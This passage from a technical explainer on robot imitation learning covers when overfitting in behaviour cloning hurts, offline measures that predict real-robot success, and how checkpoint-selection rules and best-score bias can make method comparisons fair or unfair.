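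This hypothesis might also explain the effect of dataset size. If both networks trained for the same number of steps, the one with 10,000 demonstrations trained on each of them five times as often as the one with 50,000, and could have learned to follow them more closely. But a larger dataset is also likely to contain a demonstration closer to any new situation, which should help, so the hypothesis doesn't clearly predict which dataset gives better results.

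The evidence for the third hypothesis is indirect. The feature-scaling experiment suggests that success depends on how a policy behaves in the states it reaches itself. It doesn't show that overfitting improves this behaviour, because the policies in that experiment trained on a continuous stream of new demonstrations and had no fixed dataset to overfit to. A direct test would compare how far rollouts from an early and a late checkpoint of the same run stray from the nearest demonstration.

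As the two-bowl example suggests, variation in the OCBench experts' grasps may also contribute. A policy that settles on one valid grasp for each situation could have a rising validation loss without failing more often. This would explain why success doesn't fall as the loss rises, but not why it improves.

### Offline measures that track success

Testing every checkpoint on a real robot is slow, so developers would like a measure they can compute from recordings. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared three such measures with the results of real trials. They trained diffusion-type policies, including vision-language-action models, on about 7,000 hours of robot data. Each policy received the robot's joint positions and images from three cameras. They then tested the checkpoints 50 times on each of three tasks: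 throwing bottles into a bin, loading plates into a rack and turning mugs the right way up.

| Measure | What it captures | Relation to real-world success |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | Error in the predicted direction from noise to action, on held-out data | No significant correlation |
| Training loss | The same error on training data | Lower loss went with higher success |
| Validation action error | Distance between the finished actions and the expert's, on held-out data | Lower error went with higher success; strongest correlation of the three |

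For one vision-language-action model, the validation loss fell and then rose while the robot kept getting further in its tasks. The training data was 7,000 hours long, or about 756 million frames at 30 frames per second. The longest training runs with the largest batches used about 1.8 billion examples, or roughly 2.4 passes through the data. So validation loss can rise before a network has seen any single frame many times, although neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

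The correlation with training loss doesn't prove that overfitting helps, because the checkpoints differed in architecture, batch size and length of training. A better-designed or better-trained network can have both a lower training loss and a higher success rate.

Allshire and colleagues warn that developers can lower action error by using fewer steps to get from noise to action, without improving the robot's performance. In the two-bowl example, if the first network takes a single step from pure noise, it outputs the average action, 0. Its mean squared error falls from 2 to 1, but the spatula ends up between the bowls. Comparisons of action error therefore make sense only when the number of steps is fixed.

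Huang and colleagues measure action error only during critical stretches of each held-out demonstration, such as grasps and insertions, which a vision-language model identifies. Their measure also allows for small differences in timing. In a test on 27 versions of simulated robot policies, the correlation between the ranking by error and the ranking by success was −0.87, compared with −0.61 for ordinary action error. A perfect score would be −1.

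Ordinary action error ranked five checkpoints from 20,000 to 100,000 training steps in the right order. But across policies trained on different amounts of data, its correlation with success was +0.90, so policies with larger errors tended to succeed more often. Counting only the critical moments and correcting the timing changed the correlation to −0.70. Adjusting for the size of the movements did not help, so the problem wasn't merely that large movements produce large errors.

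This may help explain why, in OCBench, a larger dataset also did slightly worse than its action error would suggest. If errors during harmless movements mask the ones that matter, measuring error only at critical moments might explain more of the difference. OCBench already labels the subtasks in each demonstration, so this should be fairly easy to test.

Even a good offline measure may not show the best stopping point in a single run. In the block-pushing experiment, the action error was about 3% higher at 60,000 steps than at 40,000, while success rose slightly. At 90,000 steps the error was almost the same as at 60,000, but success had fallen by about a fifth. Action error seems more useful for telling clearly different policies apart than for choosing among several that already imitate the expert well.

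Simulation is a closer substitute for real trials, because the policy has to act on its own observations. Allshire and colleagues rebuilt their three tasks in a simulator and compared 12 checkpoints. Success in simulation correlated at 0.85 with success on the real robot. Where no simulator exists, Hugging Face recommends watching a few attempts at intervals during training. In one of its examples, a robot had to put a cup on a rack, hand an apple to a person and turn back. After 20,000 training steps it could grasp the cup but not place it, and after 50,000 it could hand over the apple but not yet turn back. Watching attempts shows whether the policy is still learning new parts of the task, which a single average can hide.

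### When overfitting does harm

These results seem to contradict the procedure cloning experiments, where BC overfitted and failed. The contradiction is partly due to different tests. The OCBench policies had a rising loss on held-out demonstrations, while the maze policies failed in new layouts. A policy whose held-out loss is rising can still succeed when the scene resembles its training data.

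The experiments also differ in several other ways.

| Experiment | Input | Demonstrations | Policy | What is new in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, mazes | Map | 5–40 mazes | Ordinary network | Layout | Never succeeded in large new mazes |
| Yang and colleagues, sweeping | Image and arm positions | 10–1,000 | Implicit | Arrangement of particles | Overfitted quickly, according to the paper |
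| Mandlekar and colleagues | State or images | 200–300 | Several types | Starting positions | Lowest-loss and final checkpoints both worse than the best |
| He and colleagues | Images | 30, a third held out | Diffusion | Nothing | Actions still inaccurate at the lowest validation loss |
| Park and Levine | Mainly state | 10,000–50,000 | Flow | Starting positions | Success did not fall as validation loss grew |
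| Allshire and colleagues | Images and joint positions | 7,000 hours | Diffusion-type | Little; similar workspace | Progress rose as validation loss grew |

The number of demonstrations determines how far a new situation is from the nearest familiar one. Thirty cup positions spread evenly over a table 60 cm square are about 11 cm apart, so a new cup can be nearly 8 cm from the closest one. With 10,000 positions, a new cup is always within half a centimetre of one, and replaying the movement from the nearest demonstration would usually work. But in a maze, one extra wall can change which move is right, so the right move in a very similar maze may be wrong.

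Dense coverage can't be the full explanation on OCBench, however. The positions of two blocks take four coordinates, even ignoring rotation. Spread evenly, 30,000 demonstrations provide only about 13 values per coordinate, which leaves gaps of more than 4 cm on the same table. A policy that replayed whole demonstrations would often miss. If the actual policy works by recall, it must combine shorter stretches of them, such as reaching for one block at a time. It could do this because it chooses a new sequence of actions every half second.

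The type of input may also matter. OCBench's main experiments gave the policy measured positions, so there was no table grain or shadow to fit. Park and Levine repeated the basic result with three cameras on a single-block task, and overfitting again didn't necessarily hurt. But that policy trained on randomly cropped images, which limits how closely it can fit their details, and the test didn't cover the effect of dataset size.

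Other results suggest that fitting images too closely can hurt even in a familiar scene. When Mandlekar and colleagues stopped randomly shifting the training images, success fell by 47% on the nut task and by 35% on a two-arm task. When a real robot had to move a can, success fell from 73.3% to 26.7%.

The large-scale experiments had little visual variety. Allshire and colleagues surrounded their robots with white walls on three sides, partly to keep background changes from affecting the tests. Many of the policies also worked outside this enclosure, but the team found one case of harmful overfitting to the surroundings. For a box-folding task, they recorded the original demonstrations inside the enclosure and later corrections outside it. Training on the corrections alone made the policy worse, which the team attributes partly to misleading correlations with the two settings.

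Longer training may make a policy's movements more precise but also make the policy choose among them using irrelevant details of the image, which would reconcile the findings. In a familiar scene, the policy can still choose the right movement from those details, so only the gain in precision shows. When the background or layout changes, choosing the wrong movement could outweigh that gain. This would fit the cup experiments, where the policy moved accurately but sometimes along the wrong path.

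The experiments above don't test this account directly. The simplest test would be to run the checkpoints of one image-based policy in familiar and altered scenes. If the account is right, the success rate should peak earlier in training in the altered scenes than in the familiar ones. Repeating the test with an ordinary squared-error policy would show whether the effect depends on diffusion or flow training. Repeating it with 30, 1,000 and 30,000 demonstrations would show how much the effect depends on coverage.

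## How can early stopping make a comparison fair or unfair?

Two methods rarely perform best at the same point in training, so the choice of checkpoint can determine which one appears better. Suppose methods A and B have the following true success rates in new scenes (the numbers are invented).

| Training steps | 100,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60% | 80% | 75% | 65% | 55% |
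| Method B | 40% | 55% | 65% | 70% | 72% |

If researchers compare the final checkpoints, B scores 17 points higher than A. This penalises A for training past its peak, although a developer who knew about the peak would have stopped at 200,000 steps. If they compare each method's best score instead, A scores 8 points higher than B.

A different problem with the best score is that A's peak can only be found by running every checkpoint in the test scenes. A developer about to put a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen can't do that, so they might never pick the 80% checkpoint.

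### Four rules for choosing a checkpoint

Each rule below can be used to answer a reasonable question. The last column shows the rules applied to the example, assuming both methods have their lowest validation loss at 200,000 steps.

| Rule | Question it answers | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoint | How good is the method after a fixed amount of training? | B by 17 |
| Lowest validation loss | How good is it if nobody can run the policy before deployment? | A by 25 |
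| Best score on selection rollouts, then fresh test rollouts | How good is it if the developer can afford some trials first? | A by about 8, with enough selection rollouts |
| Average of the last three checkpoints | How good is a typical checkpoint late in training? | B by 4 |

The result of the final-checkpoint rule depends on the length of training. If the researchers had trained for only 200,000 steps, A would have won by 25 points, so they need to fix the length before they see any test scores. Averaging the scores of the last three checkpoints has the same weakness, but it reduces the random error by about 40% if the scores come from independent rollouts.

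The validation-loss rule needs no rollouts, but it often picks a poor checkpoint. In *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) tested this rule on eight simulated two-armed tasks. They trained ten flow policies per task, saved 12 checkpoints from each run and ran 200 rollouts of each checkpoint. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was the best one in 31% of runs, compared with 8% for a random choice. On average, its success rate fell short of the best checkpoint's by 24% of the gap between the run's best and worst checkpoints. The shortfall was 50% when checkpoints were chosen by the squared error of the finished actions, although Allshire and colleagues had found action error to be the better guide on real robots.

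The rule can also be unfair, because it may suit one policy better than another. In real-robot tests by Kim and colleagues, ranking a diffusion policy's checkpoints by validation loss put them in almost the reverse order of their performance, while for π0.5, on different tasks, validation loss was moderately useful. With auxiliary BC, the total loss includes the error in the extra prediction, which could determine when that loss is lowest. A comparison with plain BC should therefore use the action loss to decide when to stop both.

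RACE, the paper's proposed method, is a better offline measure. It compares the policy's error at each step with how much successful demonstrations differ from one another in similar situations. An error within that range scores 1, and a larger one scores less. RACE then multiplies the scores up to each step and averages these running products, so early mistakes lower the result more than late ones. In a ten-step demonstration where every other step scores 1, a score of 0.2 at step 3 gives an average of 0.36, while the same score at step 9 gives 0.84.

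RACE chose the best checkpoint in 44% of the simulated runs, and its choices fell short of the best by only 8% of the range. The best checkpoint was among its top five in 95% of runs, so RACE is useful for shortlisting. These results used settings tuned for each task. With shared settings, the average rank correlation with success fell from 0.80 to 0.69. Kim and colleagues say that the selected checkpoints still need real trials.

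### How much the best score exaggerates

Even a developer who can run every checkpoint shouldn't report the highest score as the policy's success rate, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually inflated by chance.

Suppose that every checkpoint truly succeeds 78% of the time and that researchers score each one on 50 independent rollouts. The standard error of a score is

σ = √(0.78 × 0.22 / 50) ≈ 0.059,

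or 5.9 percentage points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of K scores will on average be too high by

σ × m(K),

where m(K) is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. This is about 1.16 for 5 draws and 1.87 for 20.

| Checkpoints tested | Average excess, normal approximation | Average excess, exact binomial calculation |
|---|---|---|
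| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 10.9 | 10.3 |
| 50 | 13.2 | 12.2 |

The approximation is slightly too high because a success rate can't exceed 100%. If one team tests 20 checkpoints of its new method and 5 of the baseline, the new method will appear about 4 points better even if the two are equally good. In fresh rollouts of the chosen checkpoints, both methods would average 78%.

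These figures apply when all the checkpoints are equally good. If one is clearly better than the rest, luck has less influence on which one scores highest, and the excess is smaller.

Researchers often test all checkpoints on the same random seeds, and therefore on the same starting layouts. An easy set of layouts then raises every score together, which doesn't affect which checkpoint wins. If r is the correlation between the scores of any two checkpoints, the average excess becomes

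σ × m(K) × √(1 − r).

With r = 0.5, the excess falls to 4.8 points for 5 checkpoints and 7.7 for 20, so the gap between them is still about 3 points. Sharing seeds reduces the bias but does not remove it. The shared layouts may also be easier or harder than usual, so the final test needs new ones.

The Minecraft agent's improvement from 9.5 to 13.1 shows how large this effect can be. In Kanervisto and colleagues' experiments, scores had a standard deviation of 10 to 16 between games, so an average over 200 games has a standard error of 0.7 to 1.1. Even if the agent's true ability never changed, the best and worst of 20 such averages would differ by 2.6 to 4.2 points on average. The observed difference of 3.6 points falls within that range. It passed an ordinary significance test, but that test assumes the researchers chose the two checkpoints before seeing the scores.

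### When the selection rule changes the winner

Choosing on test data can also favour a method that nobody could have tuned without that data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) showed this with image classifiers in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They trained on several kinds of images, called domains, and tested on a domain absent from training. For each method, they tried 20 random combinations of settings (hyperparameters), such as the learning rate.

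They then chose among the 20 networks by accuracy, measured in one of three ways: on held-out images from the training domains, with one training domain left out completely, or on images from the test domain. The table shows test accuracy in per cent for ordinary training and for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method meant to find features on which the same classifier works best in every training domain.

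| Chosen on | Ordinary training, seven datasets | IRM, seven datasets | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images, training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| A left-out training domain | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

In Colored MNIST, the colour of the handwritten digits is a misleading clue, much like the backgrounds in the earlier examples. IRM leads by nearly 12 points, but only when test-domain images are used to choose the network. Some of IRM's 20 networks had evidently learned to rely less on colour, but there was no way to identify them from the training domains.

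The researchers limited this use of test data to 20 looks per method, with no early stopping, and still did not consider it a valid way to benchmark. They argue that a method is incomplete until its developers specify how to choose its settings. Likewise, if a method produces a robot policy that generalises well only at the right checkpoint, its developers need to specify how to choose that checkpoint.

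Leaving out a training domain for validation did worse on average than using held-out images, mostly because of Colored MNIST, even though a left-out domain seems like the natural substitute for a new environment. The equivalent for robots would be to choose checkpoints using tables or backgrounds left out of training. Whether this helps probably depends on how closely those changes resemble the ones in the test.

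In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in simulated robot control. They point out that researchers routinely tune imitation methods on the task's true reward, although a developer with that reward could train on it directly. They trained more than 10,000 agents on nine tasks, using BC and two other imitation methods. Then they simulated developers who each tried 25 combinations of settings and kept the agent that scored best on a given measure.

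When the developers could see the true reward and stop early, all three methods matched or beat the expert on almost every task. BC did significantly better than the expert on a task where a robot hand turns a pen. Hussenot and colleagues attribute such results to the selection process, since the methods only try to match the expert. A developer who evaluates 25 combinations 20 times each chooses among 500 candidates. In the 78% example, the best of 500 equally good candidates would score about 94%.

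When the simulated developers chose without the reward, performance on the four robot-hand tasks dropped sharply. The best substitute for the reward was how closely the states the agent reached matched those in the demonstrations. This worked better than action error. It still requires rollouts, but nobody has to judge whether they succeeded. For images, the states would first have to be turned into features.

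Other substitutes may work better in some settings. *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) reports that selecting agents by its own substitute reward gave better agents than selecting them by the policy's loss or by a distance between distributions. It also plots the selected agent's score next to the highest test score during training, so readers can see how much lower the score is when the agent is selected without test access.

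### The sweeping comparison again

Yang and colleagues used the best-score rule in the sweeping task, so BC and auxiliary BC kept their peak scores even if they got worse later. Procedure cloning still scored higher than both, which supports the ranking.

The rule could still have helped procedure cloning slightly. A method that stays near its best for a long time has more checkpoints that could score high by luck than one that peaks and then falls. If procedure cloning had 20 checkpoints near its best level and BC had 5, the imbalance would be the same as in the calculation above, even though the team tested both methods equally often.

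The size of the lead is much less certain, especially if 83.9% is compared with the published 78.2% for implicit BC. Florence and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 2.7 points for three trained models with ten rollouts each. If Yang and colleagues' individual evaluations were about this noisy, and they tested 50 checkpoints as they did in the mazes, the best score would be too high by about 2.25 × 2.7, or 6 points. A policy that stayed at 78.2% throughout training would then have an expected best score of about 84%, so luck alone could produce the entire gap.

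This is only a rough upper estimate, because the 2.7 points come from three models and include real differences between them. The bias would also be much smaller if Yang and colleagues averaged the curves of their ten runs before taking the highest point. The noise would then fall to about 0.9 points and the expected excess to about 2, which would explain only part of the gap with the published figure. Most of the bias should cancel out in the comparison with the BC policies they trained themselves, because they applied the same rule to every method.

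To estimate the bias properly, readers would need to know:

- how many checkpoints the team tested, and with how many rollouts each
- whether it took the maximum for each run or from the average curve
- whether all checkpoints and methods faced the same particle arrangements
- the early-stopped scores of implicit BC and auxiliary BC as numbers, with the spread between runs.

Fresh rollouts from the chosen checkpoints would remove the luck from the scores, but the team would still have used test scores to choose those checkpoints. To measure what the methods achieve without test access, the team would need to choose checkpoints on a separate set of layouts.

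Tuning adds further uncertainty because Florence and colleagues chose their settings on a simpler task, pushing particles across a plane with a stick, and reused the best ones for the two-armed task. On the simpler task, changing only the number of layers raised implicit BC's score from 78.7% to 82.6%, although part of this difference may be noise. Yang and colleagues followed the same training procedure, which makes the comparison between their own policies fairer. But nobody knows how well implicit BC would do on the two-armed task with settings chosen for that task.

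### Testing whether one policy is better

Once the researchers have chosen the checkpoints, they need enough new rollouts to compare their success rates reliably. If 83.9% and 78.2% were pass/fail success rates from 50 rollouts each, the standard error of the difference would be 7.8 points, which is larger than the 5.7-point difference. They would need about 740 rollouts per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the 5% significance level.

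Sweeping needs far fewer rollouts, because its score is the fraction of particles in the bowls. Moving 45 of 55 particles scores much higher than moving 20, while a pass/fail score might count both attempts as failures. If the spread of 2.7 points came entirely from differences between rollouts, the standard deviation of a single rollout would be about 8.5 points, and about 35 rollouts per policy would be enough.

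Running both policies on the same layouts can also help. Suppose both succeed on 130 of 200 layouts, only the new policy succeeds on 30, only the baseline on 14, and neither on 26. The success rates are 80% and 72%. Treating them as independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.06. But only the 44 layouts where the results differ show which policy is better, and a 30 to 14 split among them gives a p-value of about 0.02.

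If an evaluation on a real robot stops as soon as the difference looks significant, an ordinary test produces too many false positives. Checking at the 5% level after each of five equal batches gives about a 14% chance of declaring a difference when there is none. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces STEP, a test that allows such repeated checks. It limits the probability of wrongly declaring the new policy better, and it uses more trials when the gap between the policies is smaller. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends this approach to graded scores, so it would suit the sweeping task.

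Both tests compare two particular policies. A significant result doesn't show that one training method is better than the other, because another training run might have produced a better or worse policy. More rollouts of the same policy would not reduce this uncertainty, so claims about methods need several training runs, and the reported uncertainty has to include the differences between them. Kim and colleagues draw a random sample of tasks, then a random sample of training runs within each task, and recalculate the average. They do this 10,000 times and use the spread of the averages to measure the uncertainty.

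### A protocol for comparing the methods

To test whether predicting the goal improves generalisation in a simulated task such as sweeping, an experiment could compare plain BC, auxiliary BC, procedure cloning and the version suggested earlier that predicts the coordinates after the action.

1. Before training, choose the main score, the length of training, the rule for picking checkpoints and the smallest difference that would matter. Use "best score on selection rollouts, then fresh test rollouts" as the main rule.
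2. Divide the layouts into separate sets for training, selection and testing. If the claim is about new backgrounds, the selection set should also contain backgrounds that are absent from training, and the test set should contain different ones again.
3. Give every method the same tuning budget, for example 20 random combinations of settings with the same amount of training and the same number of selection rollouts. Include the weight of the extra loss among the settings. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) estimates the expected best performance for a given number of random trials, which also shows whether a method wins only after extensive tuning.
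4. Train each method ten times with its chosen settings. Give all methods the same demonstrations in each run, and save 20 checkpoints at the same training steps.
5. Run every checkpoint on the same 50 selection layouts and pick the best one from each run. Don't use these scores as the final result.
6. Test the chosen checkpoint, the one with the lowest validation action loss and the last three on the same 200 new layouts. This gives results for all four rules. With four methods and ten runs each, steps 5 and 6 take at most 80,000 rollouts, which is realistic only in simulation. On a real robot, an offline measure or a simulator can first reduce the checkpoints to a shortlist, as long as every method gets a shortlist of the same length.
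7. Compare the methods layout by layout, and calculate the uncertainty by resampling both training runs and layouts. Report the size of the difference with its interval as well as any p-value.
8. Publish the full training curves for every run, showing the losses and the success on training and selection layouts, with the number of rollouts behind each point. Readers can then see when each method peaks, how long it stays there and whether another stopping rule would change the winner.
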